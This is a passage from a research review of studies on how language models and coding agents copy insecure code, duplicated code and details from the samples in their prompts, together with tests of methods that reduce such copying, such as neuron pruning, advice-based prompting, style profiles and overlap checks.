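| Two task files | 49% |
| All three task files | 96% |
| All three project files, no task files | 4% |

Even among the task files, the location of examples could matter more than their number. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example in 11 of 15 trials when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never followed two examples in the other task files. The number of insecure functions in a project may therefore be a poor predictor of how often an agent will copy them.

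An example from elsewhere may have a great deal of influence when it is the best match available, but little otherwise. This could reconcile the 4% with the OpenSC case, where the agent copied from a file for a different card. The project files in Zhu and colleagues' experiment always competed with task files that used the usual option, whereas in the OpenSC run the agent found no closer function.

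Agents also favored closely related code in four open-source projects in three programming languages. They handled errors the same way as the related files in all 945 working programs that the researchers could classify. They also matched the related files' response layout in 355 of 417 programs (85%).

### Duplicated code and outdated interfaces

Agents also add code that does the same job as code the project already has. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) compared changes proposed by agents and by people in crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used embeddings to compare each new function with every existing one, and scored each change by the highest similarity found. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

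An agent could produce this kind of duplication without copying. It might never have opened the existing function and written a similar one because both are standard solutions, in which case the right remedy would be to show it more of the project. The score is also the highest value over all the new functions, so a change that adds more functions is more likely to score high. The data come from a single project, in which agents and people may have worked on different things.

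There is even less evidence that agents copy outdated interfaces. A software library's interface is the set of functions it offers to other programs, and the library's developers sometimes mark old functions as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using them. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to old training data and a lack of current information about the libraries. A project full of deprecated calls could well make the problem worse, but there seems to be no controlled test that changes only those calls and measures what an agent writes.

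Untidy code in general may also influence what agents write. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared clean and messy versions of the same projects in 660 trials with Claude Code. The agent passed the tests equally often in both, though it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens in the clean versions. The tests checked only whether the new code worked, so the pass rates don't show whether it was as tidy as the code around it.

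### Could copied flaws multiply?

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which an agent copies a vulnerability, the project accepts it, and later agents copy the new version too. They tested only one step of this cycle.

Their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough calculation of what might happen as an agent keeps adding functions to a project. Suppose the agent writes an insecure function 9% of the time when all related functions are secure and 58% of the time when all are insecure, that the chance rises linearly in between, and that nobody fixes the insecure functions. The next ten functions would then include about five insecure ones if the project started with ten insecure functions, and about one if it started with ten secure functions.

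In the long run, the insecure share settles at 0.09 / (1 − 0.49), or about 18%, from either starting point. Copying would roughly double the agent's 9% rate beside secure code, but it would not make all of the project's code insecure. The number of vulnerabilities would still grow with the project. The straight line is a guess, and results such as the effect of file position suggest that the real relationship is less regular.

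### Experiments with successive changes

Cuadron and Gupta studied what happens when agents build on their own work. They took 280 series of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent received each request in a new conversation, with the code as the previous conversations had left it. It didn't learn whether its work had passed the hidden tests.

On average, the ten agents finished 51% of the series with every test passing. In 39% of the series, they also got every request right at the first attempt and broke nothing along the way. Compounding explains much of this, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would get all 20 right 36% of the time.

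The success rate on the next request is more informative. It fell as the number of earlier requests with uncorrected failures grew.

| Success on the next request (%) | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |

Some of the decline occurs because failures cluster around difficult requests. To control for this, the researchers gave agents the same requests on the original developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. Agent-written code that had passed the tests was almost as good a base as human code, with an average difference of about one percentage point.

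Earlier mistakes therefore caused later failures, but not necessarily through copying. A new feature can fail because it relies on a broken function, even if the agent copies nothing from that function. The causes Cuadron and Gupta list include breaking existing behaviour and leaving out part of the request, but not imitating an earlier error.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked at the design of the code instead. Agents wrote programs from scratch and then extended them several times, with 196 stages across 36 problems. Duplicated code grew by 96% over a problem, while the density of other wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven options when one shared function would have worked. This looks like an agent using its own earlier code as a template.

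A second measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. A function's complexity here is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines, so a 100-line function with 20 paths has a complexity of 200. If the rest of the program is five 25-line functions with four paths each, they add 100, and erosion is 200/300, or 67%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects that the researchers used for comparison.

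The comparison with human changes is loose because a stage in the experiment adds a whole feature, while a human change can be a few lines. The researchers also did not replace an agent's code with a cleaner version partway through, so they could not separate the effect of the agent's earlier code from the growing difficulty of the task.

Their test of prompts gives some evidence against simple imitation. Telling agents to avoid wasteful code lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. If agents mainly matched the quality of existing code, starting with cleaner code should have slowed the later decline, but in most cases it did not.

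Models can also add vulnerabilities when they revise code repeatedly. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that models introduced vulnerabilities at higher rates in later rounds of changes than in early ones, sometimes while fixing more obvious problems. At least some of these vulnerabilities are new mistakes rather than copies of existing ones, so the increase doesn't measure copying.

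### Records from real projects

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of field data. The researchers ran automatic checks on code before and after 302,600 changes in which an AI tool had left a trace in the project's records. The changes introduced 484,366 problems, 89.3% of which made code harder to maintain without necessarily causing errors. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

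An agent can copy a flaw that stays in a project, but this study doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers recorded whether a problem was new to the changed lines, but not whether the agent had read an older example of it. They also did not report how long comparable human mistakes last.

Comparisons with human code give mixed results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents' proposed changes were less likely than people's to contain signs of insecure code, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 10% of human changes had such a sign, about 6.5% of agents' changes would. For example, agents wrote passwords directly into the code less often. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the release of the models that Sun and colleagues tested.

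Studies of projects before and after they adopted AI tools disagree as well. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that 16 of 20 kinds of automatic warning became more common after projects adopted Cursor. New warnings about complex code rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month. These are counts, so projects that produce more code will have more warnings even if its quality stays the same. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural problems after Java projects adopted agents.

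In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab found that people modify agent code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the modifications correct errors. The lower rate could mean that agent code is better or that it gets less attention.

None of these studies traces a flaw from an older file to an agent's new code. To do that, researchers would need to know which files the agent had read and whether they contained the same flaw, then compare the result with similar projects where the flaw had already been fixed. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study plan with no reported results yet, proposes comparing how the same software develops with human and agent changes. That could show whether quality declines faster under agents, but identifying copying would also require a version of each project with the original flaws repaired.

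## Tests of methods that reduce copying

A good method removes unwanted copying while keeping the output in the form the sample was meant to show, which is lost if the sample is deleted. Few experiments measure both effects, and many measure only whether the final answer is correct.

### Switching off copying neurons

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, tried to remove copying by pruning neurons inside the model. They define copying bias as giving a wrong answer that is one of the answers shown in the examples. In their test case, counting vowels, the correct answer after "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →" is 3. An answer of 1 or 2 counts as a copying error, while 4 is an ordinary mistake. This definition also counts some accidental matches as copying, because a model that guesses small numbers will sometimes answer 1 or 2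 by chance.

On three simple tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, most of the mistakes made by GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were copying errors. Ali and colleagues suspected that a small set of neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, caused them. To find these neurons, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an output:

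1. They collected vowel-counting prompts on which the model made a copying error.
2. For each neuron, they raised its value from zero to its normal level, w, in 20 steps. At each step, they calculated how steeply the gap between the probabilities of the copied answers and the correct answer was changing.
3. They added up these slopes to give each neuron a score, and averaged the scores over all the prompts.

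In outline, the score for one prompt is

score = (w / 20) × the sum, for r from 1 to 20, of the slope of the gap at r × w / 20

The score approximates how much the gap changes as the neuron goes from off to its normal level. If the gap is 0.42 with the neuron off and 0.50 at its normal level, the score is about 0.08.

The researchers then pruned the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They pruned one block, or layer, at a time and tried every share from 1% to 10% of its neurons. They kept the combination of block and share that worked best on further vowel-counting problems and used it unchanged on 18 other tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, with two examples in the prompt.

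| Accuracy before and after pruning (%) | GPT2-Small | Bloom-1.1B | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a letter to lower case | 94, 98 | 66, 70 | 89, 98 |
| Give the next letter | 17, 55 | 41, 60 | 44, 50 |
| Give the past tense | 25, 38 | 65, 72 | 49, 65 |
| Name a country's capital | 22, 22 | 37, 42 | 40, 45 |

Removing the copying neurons improved most results or left them unchanged, and the losses were small. For example, with four examples in the prompt, Bloom-560M's accuracy at naming the continent of a place fell from 66% to 63%. Removing random neurons instead usually changed little. In one case, removing random neurons raised GPT2-Small's accuracy at capitalising a letter from 24% to 34%, but removing the copying neurons raised it to 53%.

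Neurons found through vowel counting also affected grammar and geography tasks, which supports the idea of a general copying mechanism. But Ali and colleagues counted copying errors directly on only three tasks, so on the others the evidence for less copying is a rise in accuracy. Most of the models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also tested Llama-2 and Llama-3, but only on sentiment labelling and counting objects. An answer of one word or number has no layout or tone to preserve, so these tests cannot show whether pruning would preserve the layout and tone wanted in a document.

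### What a model loses when it copies less

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured the damage from suppressing repetition. They collected 1,000 texts in which a model had begun to repeat itself, and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition started. They called the neurons whose activity rose most "repetition neurons".

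In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers switched off 250 of these neurons, about 0.05% of the total, in either the middle or the late layers. In a separate test, they switched off the top 3% of induction heads. They then gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise patterns such as "X H X H". Recall is the share of patterned sequences the model labelled correctly. BLEU, in the last column, scores translations out of 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

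| Part switched off | Change in recall, percentage points | Change in translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer repetition neurons | −1.5 to −7 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Late-layer repetition neurons | −38 to −68 | −3.6 to −12 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −53 to −77 | Not reported |

Switching off the middle-layer neurons, the late-layer neurons or the induction heads reduced repetitive output, by up to 40% for the late-layer neurons. Only the middle-layer neurons could be removed without badly damaging the model's ability to learn from examples. Removing the late-layer neurons and the induction heads together cut recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks.

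These neurons make a model repeat its own text in loops, which may involve different components from copying a client's name out of a sample. The harm caused by removing induction heads is more directly relevant, because the same heads copy names and recognise patterns. Masking entrainment heads also helped only partly. It removed much of the rise in a statement's probability but recovered little of the lost accuracy.

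Some tasks also require copying. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a set of prompts, 10.6% of which ask for exact reproduction, such as repeating a user profile unchanged. In others, copying is incidental and often undesirable. A model that copies less might leave "Harlow Dental" out of the Calder update, but it might also misspell "Calder Freight".

Suppressing copying doesn't make a model produce the right answer either. *From Copying to Composition* tested this during training, using invented words whose correct endings never appeared together in any example. The researchers penalised ten attention heads in a 360-million-parameter model for attending to the misleading ending. The heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct word.

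Training the model on practice questions worked much better. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text that included 3% practice documents, which contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Before this training, the model gave the copied answer 82% of the combined probability of the copied and correct answers. After 50 million tokens, that share was close to zero and the model wrote the correct word 56% of the time. By the end of training, it was nearly always right, with almost no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text.

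Five larger models trained on similar documents all did very well on the invented words, but none improved overall on other tests of combining rules, and two did worse on one of those tests. Training on invented word endings therefore seems unlikely to teach a model which parts of a client update to reuse.

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of examples during training affects copying. They trained models on tasks such as translation, with labelled examples in the prompt. When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using relevant ones. When the examples were always similar to the test item, the models became somewhat more likely to copy an answer blindly, and in most settings they did worse when no close example was available.

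Malu and colleagues measured blind copying by shuffling the answers among the examples and checking how closely the model's output matched an answer attached to an unrelated question. The best training mixture included prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. Models trained this way still benefited from similar examples, without the increase in blind copying. This method is closer to what Tom needs than suppression is, but he would have to train the model himself.

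### Turning a worked solution into advice

A user can also process a sample before the model writes its answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning models in *From Harm to Help*. They took questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they found similar problems with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

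Adding these solutions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. With one solution, accuracy fell by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA. With three, it fell by up to 35% on AIME and 4–8% on GPQA. Some of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their drop in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues blame two failures: copying steps from a problem that only looks similar, and failing to apply a useful method. They illustrate these with individual cases but do not count how often each occurs. In one case, the sample solution ruled out choosing two neighbouring items. The new problem was to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which allows two in a row. The model anchored on the sample's rule and ruled out every neighbouring pair.

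Their main example of copied steps is less convincing. The sample split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. That is correct if the number uses each digit once, because the two sums must total 36 and differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible only if both are 18. The supposedly copied step was therefore not a mistake, although the model also had to make the last digit even.

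Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the worked solution away from the final answer:

1. The model compares the sample question with the new one and lists similarities and differences.
2. It uses this comparison and the worked solution to write general advice.
3. It works through the new question with the advice but without the solution.
4. It writes the answer from the question and its new working.

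A longer version, I2S+, adds as many as three rounds in which the model suggests, checks and makes improvements to its working. The table compares both versions with answering directly and with majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Neither of these two methods uses a sample.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
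| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

On AIME, GPT-4.1 improved from 34% to 48% with I2S, and o1-mini improved by 2.7 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so 14 points is about four problems. Voting, which uses no worked solution, did about as well as I2S+. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the model more attempts. I2S+ also beat a method in which the model repeatedly revised its own answer without samples, so the advice probably contributed something. On AIME, that method scored 45.3%, 56.7% and 34.7% for the three models in the table.

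A simpler version supports hiding the sample. The model had access to the sample, a worked solution, while reasoning but not while writing its answer. It performed better than when the sample stayed available, but worse than with no sample. The reasoning can evidently carry the sample's influence into the answer after the sample is removed.

*ReSpark* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to data reports. It extracts the aims of an old report and matches them to new data before writing a new report. For the Harlow update, such aims might be to say where the project stands and to ask for anything the agency needs by a certain date, with no reference to 46 hours or a launch.

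### Samples, descriptions and blank templates

A user could supply a written description, such as this list of aims, instead of a sample. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with samples on research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Three models were given four earlier texts by the same person. In one condition, the models wrote directly from these samples. In another, they first filled in a profile covering 28 aspects of style, such as sentence length and typical openings, and then wrote from the profile alone. In a third, they wrote a draft from the samples and revised it twice using both the samples and the profile.

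The table shows the results for reviews. METEOR measures how much wording the output shares with the review the person wrote. GPT-5.4-nano graded the format from 1 to 5.

| Product reviews | METEOR, samples | METEOR, profile | METEOR, both | Format, profile | Format, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.281 | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.274 | 2.84 | 1.84 |
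| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.253 | 0.210 | 0.256 | 3.36 | 1.91 |

Writing from the profile alone gave lower overlap scores than writing from samples in all 27 comparisons across models, tasks and measures. But people reuse their own phrases, so copying a phrase from an old review can increase overlap with the new one. Part of the gap may therefore come from reduced copying, and the study does not measure how much.

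The profile gave better formatting than the samples in six of nine combinations of model and task. Patel and colleagues plan to remove "sample-format artifacts" from the prompts, which suggests that some models imitated the way the prompt laid out the samples. A profile can also leak details, because it quotes phrases as evidence. One profile contained a reviewer's complete sign-off. If a profile of Tom's writing quoted "within the budget we agreed in March" as a typical phrase, the model could repeat the claim without seeing the Harlow update.

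Choosing samples involves a similar compromise. In Patel and colleagues' tests, a user's most relevant texts always led to higher overlap scores than randomly chosen ones. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that imitations of emails scored 95.4% on an authorship test with the usual five samples, but 81.3% with samples on the same topic as the new text. For news articles, the score fell from 96.4% to 92.0%. Relevant samples may supply more of the right words, while a wider range seems to convey more of the person's style.

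Fewer examples can also be enough if they are varied. In *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025), a strategy that favoured variety gave the best accuracy with an average of 2.74 examples, while the other strategies used more than six. The study measured problem solving, not copying. No experiment seems to have compared how many names and phrases a model copies when given one finished document with how many it copies when given several varied ones.

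A blank template has no client names or false totals to copy, but a model may still fill in sections that do not apply. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own radiology model, includes one test with a template for reporting a chest X-ray. The template marked three sections as optional, none of which applied. All four models followed the headings, but only the company's model and GPT-5.4 left out all three optional sections.

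One case chosen by a company cannot show how often this happens, and the test did not include a filled-in report for comparison. The test does suggest that unwanted structure remains a problem even after a sample's content is removed.

### Adding random words and asking for variety

In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested whether putting a random word or sentence before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" makes a model's outputs more varied. Each model answered 100 such questions 100 times, with a different random addition each time. The table gives the median number of different answers per question.

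| Different answers in 100 lists of ten | Plain request | With a random word | With a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |

The researchers also calculated entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly:

entropy = −the sum over all answers of p × log₂ p

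Here p is an answer's share of all the items listed. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. With random words, Gemma's average entropy rose from 3.85 to 4.16, or from about 14 equally common answers to 18. The number of different answers nearly doubled, so many of the new ones must have been rare.

Some of the added variety may be mistakes. A second set of questions asked for ranked items, such as the ten largest African countries by area, where any answer beyond the ten correct ones is wrong. On this set, random words raised Gemma's median number of different answers from 22 to 32. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no decline in quality, but they did not score the answers for accuracy. Their listed results for random strings of letters are identical to those for random words, so they add no evidence.

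None of the prompts contained a sample output, so the study does not show whether adding a random word would weaken a sample's influence. The random word could also have an influence of its own, since even a random word in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output.

Asking directly for variety can change the wording more than the ideas. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that doing so lowered the overlap between outputs from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash by 33.6%. The vocabulary became more varied, but the mix of exercise types barely changed. A teacher who asked for variety might get word problems about different objects that all require the same calculation.

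More variety can also mean lower quality. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that models could give different answers when shown their earlier ones, but that the answers became less useful as users asked for more of them, especially with larger models. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all possible answers at once produced the widest range and the lowest average quality, while asking for one at a time produced the highest quality.

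### Checking the finished text

Automatic overlap checks can find long copied passages after a model has written its answer. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) describes two sets of 324 drafts in which Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 imitated a person from one writing sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap with the sample was 0.07 for Opus and 0.09 for GPT-5.5, but one Opus draft scored 0.56. Because a low average can include a heavily copied draft, a user needs to check each one.

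A high overlap score does not prove copying, because people also repeat themselves. Gupta and Ishihara found this when they compared genuine reviews by the same authors. Copied ideas can also produce a low score. In the earlier experiment with damaged models, a paraphrase kept a sentence's main claim but shared no more than five consecutive words with it. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) treats word overlap with an author's texts as a warning that a model may have reproduced their content, and measures similarity of style separately.

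Patel and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how well a search for shared runs of eight words detects copying. In one test, DeepSeek revised its abstracts while it could see the real abstract, and was told not to copy its phrases. Even so, 57% of the revised abstracts shared a run of eight words with the real one that appeared in neither the task nor the author's samples. So did 13% of the drafts DeepSeek wrote without seeing the real abstract. The matches in those drafts could be stock academic phrases, or DeepSeek may have seen some of the published abstracts in training.

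This check would miss 43% of the drafts written by a model that had seen the real abstract and wrongly flag 13% of the others. If a model had seen the abstract in 100 of 1,000 cases, the check would flag 57 of those 100 drafts and 117 of the other 900, so only 33% of the flagged drafts would come from a model that had seen it. Not all of the 43% are missed copying, because a model can see a text without reusing it.

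The number of consecutive matching words a check looks for also determines which errors it can find. A search for eight-word matches would catch "which is within the budget we agreed in March" in the Calder update, but it would miss "Harlow Dental", which is only two words long, and a false claim expressed in new words.

A model can also review the text. Coding agents found about 70% of their own copied vulnerabilities when asked. For documents, there seems to be no test of how many copied facts a separate review catches and how many correct facts it removes.

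Existing tests of revision measure quality rather than copying. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds of revision usually improved answers to mathematics and science questions, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on general questions from 51.7% to 49.3%. Patel and colleagues designed their revision steps to bring drafts closer to the samples, so the steps could increase copying as well as improve style.

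Another problem is that a reviewer that rewrites the text may itself copy from the sample, which it needs to see to recognise copied material. DeepSeek often reused an abstract it could see, despite the instruction not to. The reviewer could instead only mark suspicious passages, and another model could rewrite them from Tom's notes without seeing the Harlow update.
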